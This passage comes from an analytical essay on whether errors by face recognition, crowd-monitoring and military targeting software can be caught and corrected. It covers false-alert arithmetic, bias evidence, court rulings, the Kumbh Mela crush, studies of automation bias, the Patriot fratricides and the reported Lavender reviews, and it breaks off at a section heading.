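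A false match in a search for a missing child is usually easy to catch, because someone looks at the child before acting. Staff can also arrange a visit from the parents or a DNA test. A false match is dangerous when everyone believes it. If the police tell a mother that her son is safe in another city and close the file before she sees him, they stop looking for a boy who is still missing.

Newer software does far better, though how much better depends on the test. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the product that Essex Police use on footage of 401 volunteers, who had made about 4,000 walks past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022. At a threshold of 55, the software recognised people on the watchlist 89 percent of the time. When University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors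 past Essex's own camera vans in Chelmsford, the software identified only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*.

The laboratory's conditions were easier than those of a real search. It used watchlist photographs taken on the same day as the walks, in good light, with the volunteers facing the camera. The weather was bright, and the organisers had asked people not to look down at their phones. A family's best picture of a missing child may be two years old, and a frightened teenager may keep her hood up.

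According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the force's deployments since August 2024 have led to more than 120 arrests and helped it safeguard "several" people who were missing or at risk. To judge the search, one would also need to know how many missing people on the watchlist walked past the cameras unnoticed.

### A million faces and ten missing people

Suppose a city's cameras scan a million faces in a month, and ten of them belong to missing people on its watchlist. The laboratory estimates one false alert for every 5,700 faces if the watchlist holds 18,000 pictures, and one for every 57,000 if it holds 1,800. A longer list produces more false alerts because each face is compared with more pictures. The last row of the table uses roughly the hit rate from Chelmsford instead of the laboratory's.

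| Watchlist | Hit rate | Missing people found | Missing people overlooked | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 pictures | 89% | 9 | 1 | 175 | 5% |
| 1,800 pictures | 89% | 9 | 1 | 18 | 34% |
| 1,800 pictures | 50% | 5 | 5 | 18 | 22% |

With the longer list, 19 out of 20 alerts are wrong, even though the software wrongly flags fewer than one in 5,000 of the people it scans. This happens because the people nobody is looking for far outnumber those being sought.

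The false alert rates rest on little evidence. The laboratory searched a list of 180,000 pictures, recorded seven false alerts involving three volunteers, and divided the rate by ten and by a hundred to estimate the rates for shorter lists. Police forces report fewer false alerts. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* describes a company announcement that the software scanned 353,000 faces without a false match after Essex resumed its deployments in April 2026. At the laboratory's estimated rates, that many scans would produce about six false alerts with the shorter list and 62 with the longer one. The company has an interest in a good result, but the laboratory's estimates may well be too high.

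If an officer spent five minutes on each of the 175 false alerts, checking them all would take less than 15 hours. Police can count these errors, apologise for them and adjust the software. But if the city deletes unmatched faces at once, as London does, police can't count the missing people whom the software failed to recognise.

The operator can miss fewer people by lowering the threshold, but this produces more false alerts. Lowering it from 55 to 50 raises the hit rate in the laboratory's test from 89.3 to 91.7 percent, but with the longer watchlist it triples the false alerts, to about 526 per million faces. With only ten missing people in the crowd, the city would get about 1,460 extra false alerts for each extra person found. Paul Taylor, the scientific adviser to Britain's police chiefs, told Essex that a similar change, from 55 to 51, was not necessarily worth it.

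That advice makes sense when most people on the list are suspects whom officers can arrest another day. To find a suicidal teenager, 1,460 short conversations might be justified. A shorter list also produces fewer false alerts for each extra person found. For a separate list of 180 missing people, the same calculation gives about 15. Police could therefore use a lower threshold when searching for people in danger than when searching for suspects.

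However, the extra false alerts would affect some groups more than others. At a threshold of 50, with the full list of 180,000 pictures, the laboratory recorded false alerts in 2.67 percent of Black women's walks, 0.52 percent of all walks and none of white people's. If a city lowered its threshold to save more people, most of those wrongly stopped would be Black women, unless the city found software without this fault.

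A wrongful strike kills someone who would otherwise have lived, whereas a missed match leaves a missing person no worse off than if there had been no camera, provided the police search as hard as they did before. Essex Police list being able to move officers to other work as a benefit of the technology. If they stop checking the bus station because a camera covers it, a missing person the camera fails to match there could die when an officer would have saved them.

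### People who do not want to be found

A correct match can also do irreversible harm. Suppose a woman leaves a violent husband, who reports her missing and gives the police a photograph. Software correctly matches her face to camera footage from another city, and an officer tells her husband where she is. The police can't make him forget the address, so at best they can help her move again.

British police normally let a missing adult decide whether her family may learn where she is, and tell the family only that she is safe. This rule gives police time to intervene between the match and the phone call to her family, but only if the officer who finds her knows the rule and asks her privately. Police can also check whether the person who reported her missing has a history of abuse before they put her picture on a watchlist.

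Decisions about missing children are harder. Officers can't leave a 13-year-old at a railway station just because she refuses to go home, but sending her back to a parent who beats her may be worse than not finding her. The least risky course is to take her somewhere safe and ask why she left before telling her parents where she is. A police force that counts every returned child as a success would never notice this error.

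### Europe's exception for missing people

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. One allows targeted searches for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The other two concern serious threats, such as a terrorist attack, and suspects in certain serious crimes. A member state must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions.

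Police must then assess the effect on people's rights, register the system, and get authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an urgent case, they may start searching first and apply within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. Deletion protects the people the cameras scanned, but it can't help a woman whose husband already has her address. Another rule forbids police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on a person solely because of the software's output, but telling a relative where someone lives may have no legal effect, even if it puts that person in danger.

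The Act also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. National lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing if they consider it disproportionate. The requirement is one of the postponed high-risk duties, so it does not apply until December 2027.

Requiring two checkers to agree on a match reduces false matches but increases missed ones. Suppose each checker wrongly accepts 20 percent of false matches and wrongly rejects 10 percent of true ones, and that they judge independently. Together they accept only 4 percent of the false matches, but they also reject 19 percent of the true ones. Two checkers may also make the same mistake, since brothers who look alike to one will probably look alike to the other. For an arrest, avoiding false matches is usually worth missing more true ones.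 In a search for an abducted child, police could let either checker send an officer to look, but require both to agree before anyone uses force or tells the family.

### Warnings at the Kumbh Mela

Monitoring a crowd can mean measuring how tightly people are packed, identifying individuals, or directing force at them. Measuring density raises the fewest objections, because the software doesn't need to identify anyone. If it gives a false warning, stewards may hold people back for a few minutes, which does little harm unless there is no safe place for them to wait. The main danger is that a warning comes too late or that nobody acts on it.

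The Maha Kumbh Mela, a Hindu festival in the Indian city of Prayagraj, draws hundreds of millions of pilgrims over six weeks. In 2025 the authorities installed about 2,750 cameras there. About 250 of them used artificial intelligence to measure crowd density, according to DT Next's *AI-based surveillance to boost safety of pilgrims at Kumbh Mela*, while DW reports more than 300. Before dawn on 29 January, wooden barricades gave way, and the crowd surged over people waiting to bathe. At least 30 people died and more than 90 were injured.

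An official quoted in Context's *Did AI fail to prevent fatal stampede at India's Kumbh festival?* said the cameras had sent "timely alerts on crowd surge from every junction", but that there were too few police to prevent the jam. If he is right, the software worked but the response failed. His account is plausible, but it comes from the side that chose and praised the technology. Investigators could test it by comparing the times of the alerts with police radio messages and officers' movements.

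The engineer John Fruin estimated that at about seven people per square metre, a crowd becomes almost a fluid mass, and shock waves can lift people off their feet. By then, more police can do little. A useful warning must arrive while stewards can still close a road several hundred metres away, and someone must have the authority to close it.

The state government set up a judicial commission under a retired judge, Harsh Kumar, with a former civil servant and a former police chief. The Caravan's *Planning disaster* blames planning, and argues that the authorities could have prevented the deaths by following a crowd plan drawn up after a crush killed 316 people in 1954.

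Civil liberties investigators from PUCL (2025) found that immediately after the crush, government departments had suggested terrorism and conspiracy as causes. The government also formed a special task force and told it to start from the possibility of a conspiracy. Investigators who start there may never ask why nobody acted on an alert.

Even the number of deaths is in dispute. A BBC (2025) investigation found that officials had compensated the families of more people than they admitted had died. Some relatives therefore received money without official acknowledgement of what had happened. If the state leaves those deaths out of its records, it is also harder to learn where people died and whether the cameras had triggered warnings about those places.

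### Identifying people in a crowd

Delhi's police bought face recognition to find children but later used it to monitor peaceful protests. In July 2026 they used it at Jantar Mantar, a protest site, and identified more than 2,500 people with criminal records, according to the OECD's *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition to Identify Over 2,500 at Jantar Mantar* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database.

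Civilsdaily, an Indian exam-preparation site, reports that when someone compared 205 of these matches with official records, including those of courts and jails, at least 25 of the people turned out to have been behind bars in Delhi when the software placed them at the protest. This is thin sourcing for a serious claim, but if it is accurate, at least 12 percent of the matches in that group were wrong. The real share could be higher, because prison records can reveal errors only for people who were in prison, and someone who was at home would find it much harder to prove they weren't at the protest.

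The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false alert can record someone as present when he never went near the camera. In London, officers approach the passer-by and can discover the mistake on the spot. If police instead use a match to decide later who attended a protest, the person they accuse isn't in front of them. The Delhi police say that a match triggers no action until officers have verified it in the field. That rule is sound, but it is much harder to verify where someone was last week than to check his passport.

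London's system has a low rate of known false alerts. Between September 2024 and September 2025, it scanned more than three million faces and gave ten false alerts, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). Officers did not stop four of the people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. They arrested nobody because of a false alert, but made 962 arrests after correct ones.

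BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people were Black. The police consider the sample very small and the imbalance statistically insignificant. But even if half of everyone scanned had been Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black by chance only about one time in eighteen. The cause may be the software, or the watchlist may contain many Black faces, which would make Black passers-by more likely to be mismatched. In either case, apologising to each person does not correct the imbalance.

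Essex Police responded to evidence of such a pattern. The Cambridge researchers found that the software was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others, and that four of the six people it misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. The force paused its deployments, asked the supplier for improvements, took advice and revised its procedures before starting again. It made a real attempt to repair the system without waiting for a wrongly arrested person to complain. In its summary, however, the force claims that neither study found disproportionate false identification, which is hard to reconcile with those six cases.

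The Metropolitan Police have meanwhile expanded their use of facial recognition. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, 214 alerts led to 121 arrests, twice as many as the year before, according to Arab48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026). The system also identified 86 registered sex offenders, of whom officers arrested seven, so some of the alerts that didn't lead to an arrest were still correct.

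Railway police had less success in a trial at London stations from February to July 2026. They scanned more than 500,000 faces and received one alert, which was false. The trial cost more than £320,000, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Either almost nobody on the watchlist passed the cameras or the software missed those who did.

### What the courts have corrected

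Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, won the first major British case against live face recognition in 2020. He objected that South Wales Police had scanned his face without good legal grounds, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. The software had not mistaken him for anyone. The Court of Appeal agreed with him, largely because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. It also held that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased.

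The judges who dismissed Thompson and Carlo's claim in 2026 thought the Metropolitan Police's newer policy had fixed the faults that mattered in *Bridges*. The policy allows cameras only at crime or missing-person hotspots, in protective operations such as those at major events, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear. However, the High Court of Justice's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) explains that the judges were not assessing the technology's merits. They refused to consider expert reports on its reach and effectiveness, and the claimants had not argued that its use was disproportionate. The ruling therefore provides little evidence about how often such systems fail or whether their benefits justify the scanning.

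In 2026 the British government also announced plans for a law on police facial recognition and an independent regulator with the power to pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Someone outside the police could then stop a faulty system without waiting for a victim to sue.

The more serious errors tend to come from retrospective searches, in which police compare a picture from a crime scene with stored photographs. A suspect matched in a live deployment can show his passport within minutes, but after a retrospective search he may first hear of the match when officers arrive to arrest him. In a government-commissioned test of the software for Britain's national police database, the false positive rate was 5.5 percent for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people, according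 to Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. Britain's data protection regulator later audited the Metropolitan Police and marked three of its recommendations urgent. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that all three concerned retrospective searches.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home in January 2020 after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. They held him for about thirty hours. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. It also agreed to review earlier cases.

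Williams obtained his release, compensation and changes to the system, though the last two took more than four years. The new rule about lineups would have helped Jalil Richardson, but it binds only Detroit, so the Florida police who had him arrested were free to repeat Detroit's mistake.

### Using force on a crowd

Automated or remote-controlled weapons can make a crowd monitoring error permanent within a second. In 2022 the Israeli army installed remote-controlled turrets in the West Bank that can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps track the target, and a soldier decides whether to fire. Armies and police forces call such weapons "less lethal". They are less lethal than rifles, but the term can make the injuries they cause sound temporary.

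In 2017, the physician Rohini Haar and colleagues reviewed medical reports on 1,984 people injured by rubber bullets and similar projectiles. Fifty-three had died and 300 had permanent disabilities, many of them blindness. Doctors are more likely to write about severe injuries, so the rates of death and disability among everyone hit are probably lower. But a protester who loses an eye because software followed the wrong person suffers the same irreversible harm that states banned blinding lasers to prevent.

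Force can also cause a deadly crush in a crowd that was safe. In October 2022 Indonesian police fired tear gas inside a football stadium in Malang, and 135 people died after spectators rushed for the exits. People made that decision without any automated system. A machine that fired gas whenever it detected disorder could repeat the disaster unless it also had data on which gates were locked. Density warning systems should therefore remain separate from weapons, and a person who can see the exits should decide whether anyone may use force.

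### Errors that deserve to be called correctable

A false match can be corrected when someone checks it within minutes, with the person present, and before telling anyone else or using force. Most of London's known false alerts meet this standard. Correction can still fail, as it did when officers threatened to arrest Shaun Thompson even though they already doubted the match. An unnecessary warning about crowd density can also be corrected if people have somewhere safe to wait.

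Wrongful detention can be only partly corrected, and less so the longer the person is held. Missed matches and missed warnings can be corrected only while someone else is still looking, such as an officer at the bus station or a steward at the gate. If the authorities remove those people because they trust the cameras, they also lose the best chance of noticing what the cameras miss. The common view therefore holds for a man whom police stop for five minutes, but not for a missing girl who goes unnoticed.

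## Whether a person can stop a wrong decision in time

An officer at the bus station can notice a missing girl whom the cameras overlook, because he is looking for her himself. Most safeguards instead require a person to check the software's answer and decide, before it takes effect, whether it is wrong. Canada's directive, the EU's AI Act and the proposed rules for autonomous weapons all rely on such a person for at least some decisions. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), notes that people increasingly regard human involvement as a necessary safeguard against the errors and biases of automated decisions.

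In the formula for unrepaired harm, this person's contribution is *s*, the share of errors that someone stops in time. Reviewers can fail by accepting a machine's wrong answer (automation bias) or by rejecting a right one because it came from a machine (algorithm aversion).

### Identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, with part of the plane hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still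 in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The figure was 25 percent among people who knew somewhat more and 16 percent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so these figures measure reliance on advice, not mistakes. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, and so had good reason to consider advice.

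In May 2025 the same researchers and a colleague at West Point, the US Army's academy, gave the task to 236 cadets. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds and the others in 9.0 percent, counting rounds in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets switched about 8 percent of the time and the others about 18 percent.

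Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. That conclusion looks doubtful. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in four rounds out of nine, they would have received advice in about 524 easier rounds, which is close to the 516 the researchers counted. The researchers' total therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who keeps a correct answer after the AI confirms it has not shown aversion.

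The difference between cadets and civilians is better supported, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets had military training and lessons on AI. They also all attended an American academy, were mostly men, did better when practicing the task, and took the test three years after the civilians. The researchers adjusted for several of these differences but concede that they can't prove the training made cadets more careful.

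Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when they believed the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). Kahn and colleagues consider this a sign of good judgement, but in the experiment the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other. The same habit would help an officer who was given honest test results, but it would badly mislead an officer who relied on a company's promotional figures.

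### Checking applicants and faces

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. The participants, whose jobs involve similar decisions, chose between applicants for a job or a loan in twelve pairs. They earned more if the applicants they chose had performed well in an earlier task. About a third decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from software that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from software that used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate.

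The warning didn't protect the applicants. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, whereas those who used the discriminatory software favoured men. Professionals were just as willing to follow the discriminatory software as the fair software.

Even so, Gaudeul and colleagues describe their result as algorithm aversion, because the professionals often ignored both kinds of software. When the software graded one applicant well above the other, they still picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the software. The two findings are compatible because a reviewer can reject a lot of advice and still let the rest push her decisions in the wrong direction. An agency therefore can't show that its staff overrule the software when it is wrong just by reporting how often they overrule it.

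This kind of error is also hard to catch in a single case. A recruiter who compares one man with one woman can have a respectable reason for choosing the man, and the bias appears only when someone adds up hundreds of choices. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), therefore recommends continuously monitoring results and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

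Face matches are hard to check, even though the reviewer can see both faces, because the software picks out lookalikes and leaves the reviewer with the hardest comparisons. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) point out that tests of such software usually leave out the mistakes of the people who use it. They had students and passport officers look for fraud using a face recognition system. Both groups were wrong half the time about whether the person they were looking for was among the candidates, according to Identity Week's *Study finds super recognisers work better with face recognition tools*. Specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, but were still wrong about three times in ten.

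Experience alone does not seem to make people better at matching faces. In an earlier experiment by White, Kemp and others (2014), passport officers compared photographs with the people presenting them, and accepted 14 percent of the fraudulent photographs. They did no better than students, and officers with longer service or more training were no more accurate than their colleagues. But some individuals were very good, so the researchers suggested choosing staff for natural ability. A police force may therefore gain nothing by simply having its most senior detective check a match.

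### What a laboratory leaves out

Real operators may take more care than cadets identifying pictures, because an operator's mistake can kill someone. They also have practice and colleagues that the participants lacked. But several features of the aircraft experiments probably made errors easier to resist than they are at work.

The advice was wrong about half the time, whereas the software that agencies and armies adopt is usually right. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has approved 199 sound recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the 200th to be wrong.

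Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) mentions this order as one of the few designs that have improved decisions in experiments. An officer who receives a name from a targeting system sees the machine's answer first and has to find a reason to doubt it. Errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software gave no alert, can kill a missing person or a crowd at a gate, but the aircraft task couldn't measure them.

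The "AI" in both aircraft studies was only a line of text, so the studies reveal little about current language models, which can give reasons for their recommendations. Reasons might help a reviewer find a flaw, but Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers similarly report that people in their own experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and repeated experience with it. They also observe that millions of users have easily spotted ChatGPT's factual errors. A user can spot a false statement about something she already knows, but a reviewer judging a stranger's file may have nothing to compare the recommendation with.

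### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, others require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice, and the most demanding require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that all of them assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack. In early trials of live face recognition in London, for example, officers judged about three times as many of the computer's matches to be correct as actually were.

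His second objection is that these rules make bad systems look acceptable. An agency that would hesitate to let faulty software decide alone can adopt it once an official signs off on the results. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the companies behind the face recognition system blamed the officers' investigation, and so did the police chief, who said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. At that rate, detectives had to reject 24 false matches for every true one, and the chief, not the detectives, had decided that they should work this way.

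Green finds the same evasion in a 2016 ruling by the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. A judge had sentenced a man named Loomis after seeing his score from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court worried about the program's errors and biases, but allowed judges to use it as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green observes that the score is pointless unless it is allowed to change sentences, and that it needs to be reliable if it does.

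Green would therefore make agencies justify an algorithm before using it. They would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and present evidence that the proposed human checks work. The public would then review the explanation, and agencies couldn't use the algorithm without approval. If officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

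Defenders of human oversight can reply that the reviewers who failed had too little training, time or authority. The cadets' results give some evidence that training helps. Green accepts that training reduces automation bias but says it can't eliminate the bias, and the passport officers' results suggest that some kinds of training don't help at all. More time should help reviewers who have information to check, but the software shifted the recruiters' and bankers' choices even though they had only twelve pairs to judge.

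A person also needs the authority to reject the software's decision, but formal authority isn't enough. In follow-up interviews, some of the professionals in the European study said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. American judges have ample authority to override it, but Green cites evidence that they often do so to jail defendants whom the software recommended releasing, and that they are harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

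Some reviewers do succeed. Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His evidence therefore shows that nobody should assume a figure for *s*, not that human checks are useless. Even a reviewer who stops one wrongful eviction in ten helps the family that keeps its home. The EU's AI Act names automation bias as something supervisors should be aware of, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of that choice. But the warning that Gaudeul and colleagues gave their participants suggests that awareness may not change much.

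The article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the law should require tests of human oversight. A supervisor could run such a test by secretly adding false cases to a reviewer's ordinary work. If the reviewer catches 12 of 40, then *s* is about 30 percent. Airports already test their security staff this way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. Welfare agencies could do the same with invented claimants, and armies with invented targets, as long as someone removes the planted cases before anyone acts on them.

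### The damage before anyone intervenes

Reviewers who miss one error may still prevent the next. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, bases an argument on this point in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He assumes that complex systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, and argues that the danger of an autonomous weapon depends on how much damage it can do before a person regains control.

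If a weapon needs approval for each attack, a person who notices that it has hit the wrong target can refuse the next request. A supervised weapon continues attacking until someone intervenes. If nobody can reach it, a faulty weapon can continue until it runs out of ammunition, fuel or targets. Identical weapons can also share a fault, whereas a hundred soldiers are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. Suppose a software error makes a drone attack one civilian vehicle every ten minutes, and its supervisor needs half an hour to notice the error and recall the drone. One drone will make three wrongful attacks in that time, and a hundred drones with the same software will make three hundred.

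Scharre's argument shows that being able to intervene is valuable even when it is too late to save the first victim. The same is true of civilian systems, since Robodebt's averaging rule did most of its damage by running for years. But someone has to notice the fault, and two American accidents show how a crew that could stop an attack can fail to do so.

The Patriot missile system shoots down aircraft and other missiles. Its computer classifies what the radar detects and recommends when to fire. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot's computer misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April another Patriot misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. According to a later study cited in Brookings' *Understanding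 the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the operator accepted the computer's recommendation without checking it against the other information he had.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had little independent information to examine. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it couldn't see the wider airspace. The electronic signal that should have identified the jet as friendly also failed. A working data link would have helped these soldiers more than better training in scepticism.

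The army had also prepared its Patriots for heavy missile attacks that never came. In the first 30 days, the batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If the computer had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, a hypothetical rate, it would have raised about four false alarms in addition to the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile alarms would have been wrong. The same arithmetic applies to cameras that search a large crowd for a few missing people.

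John Hawley, a psychologist who helped the army study the accidents, concluded that people are very poor at watching an automated system and stepping in when it fails. The army later required crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. The rule is sensible, but crews typically still use automatic mode against ballistic missiles and missiles that home in on radar, and the computer had mistaken the F/A-18 and the Tornado for such missiles. If it made the same mistakes again, it would put aircraft in the category with less human control.

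### Twenty seconds per target

Patriot crews had only seconds to decide because they thought a missile was coming. The officers who reviewed Lavender's recommendations reportedly spent only seconds on each one, although most of the people on the list were not attacking anyone at the time.

The journalist Yuval Abraham published the main claims in April 2024 in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The 20-second figure comes from one of them, who said he approved dozens of targets a day. According to these sources, the army began using Lavender widely after its staff checked several hundred names and found that the system was right about 90 percent of the time about who belonged to an armed group. The ten percent error rate comes from this reported check, not from an investigation of who died.

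The Israeli army denied that it uses artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Israel has defended Gospel, its system for proposing buildings as targets, by saying that a human must always approve a strike and by likening the software to a glorified Excel sheet. The paper also notes that public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli analysts. Outsiders therefore can't check the army's account or the analysts' account against the army's records.

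In a footnote citing later reporting by The Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues call the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. The brief footnote doesn't refute the officer who described his own practice, though other officers may well have taken longer.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the problem lies higher in the chain of command. A commander who accepts a one-in-ten chance that a man isn't a militant has adopted a procedure that will cause wrongful deaths. Better analysts won't prevent those deaths, even with an hour per target, if they follow a rule that tells them to approve doubtful cases. This supports Green's complaint that focusing on the last person in the chain lets the people who designed it escape blame.

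A longer review seems to have been practical. At 20 seconds each, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At 20 minutes each, the work would take some 12,300 hours, which 37 officers, a small number for an army at war, could finish in six weeks by working eight hours a day. The constraint may have been too little information to justify 20 minutes per name, or a wish to strike faster than such a review would allow.

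### Where a delay or a second reviewer fits

The time available to stop a wrong decision varies enormously between uses, as do the consequences of taking longer. The times in the table are rough estimates because they depend heavily on the case.

| Decision | Time before it takes effect | What a reviewer could check | Risk of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a benefit | Days or weeks | Records and the claimant's own account | Some overpayment |
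| Arrest after a retrospective face search | Hours or days | Where the suspect was, and his age and build | He flees or offends again |
| Stopping someone after a live face alert | Seconds or minutes | Both pictures, then the person | He walks away |
| Bombing a suspect at home | Hours or days | Who he is and who else is in the house | He leaves or carries out an attack |
| Attack by a munition circling overhead | Minutes, if its operator can reach it | Live video of the target | The target escapes |
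| Firing at an incoming missile | Seconds | Little beyond the radar data | The missile hits |

Bombing a suspect at home, like arresting one and unlike missile defence, usually leaves time for a second look, so an army that allows itself only 20 seconds has chosen that limit. Using software that finds targets faster doesn't require the army to approve them faster. Kahn and colleagues describe how an American corps using the Maven targeting system matched, with about 20 people, the performance of a cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq. An army could have some of the people it no longer needs for finding targets check them instead.

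The chance of stopping a wrong decision depends heavily on what happens if nobody responds. Under Robodebt, a discrepancy became a debt if the person didn't respond. A Patriot in automatic mode can fire unless its crew intervenes. An agency can instead keep paying a benefit until an official confirms that it should stop, and an army can let a planned strike lapse unless someone checks again and renews the approval. A tired or absent reviewer then causes a delay instead of letting a mistake cut off a benefit or kill someone. This arrangement wouldn't work for missile defence, where inaction may kill the crew.

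A second reviewer helps most when they know something the first does not. Ray Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls commanding a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. Although three sources had agreed, his men had fired on the wrong location, perhaps because each report made the next more believable.

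Ramos concludes that machines should not make lethal decisions in close ground combat, because they can't judge intentions and context as people do. His own story is odd support for that view, since the human judgement in it failed. He also thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. Software used this way reviews the officer's judgement and gives the officer a reason to hesitate. That seems a better use of both than asking an officer to find fault with a machine's confident recommendation.

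When nobody has more information, an army can sometimes gain time to get it by exposing an unmanned vehicle to the risk, as Riesen suggests. Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2019 study of these problems for the Center for Naval Analyses, recommends moving the vehicle closer to the suspected threat before firing, which he calls tactical patience. The Patriot crews couldn't do this because they believed missiles were already on their way.

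## Whether wrongful strikes are found, explained and compensated

Nobody could help the three airmen once the Patriots' missiles had hit, but investigators could still work out why the computer had misclassified their jets, and the army could change how its crews used the system. An audit and a remedy don't depend on each other. People who contrast civilian errors with lethal ones sometimes overlook this when they claim that lethal errors can be neither audited nor remedied. An investigator can trace a wrongful strike to one line in a database without being able to help the people it killed, and an army can pay a family without ever explaining why it attacked them.

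The explanation is still useful, because an army that knows the cause of one wrongful strike can try to prevent the next.

### The school in Minab

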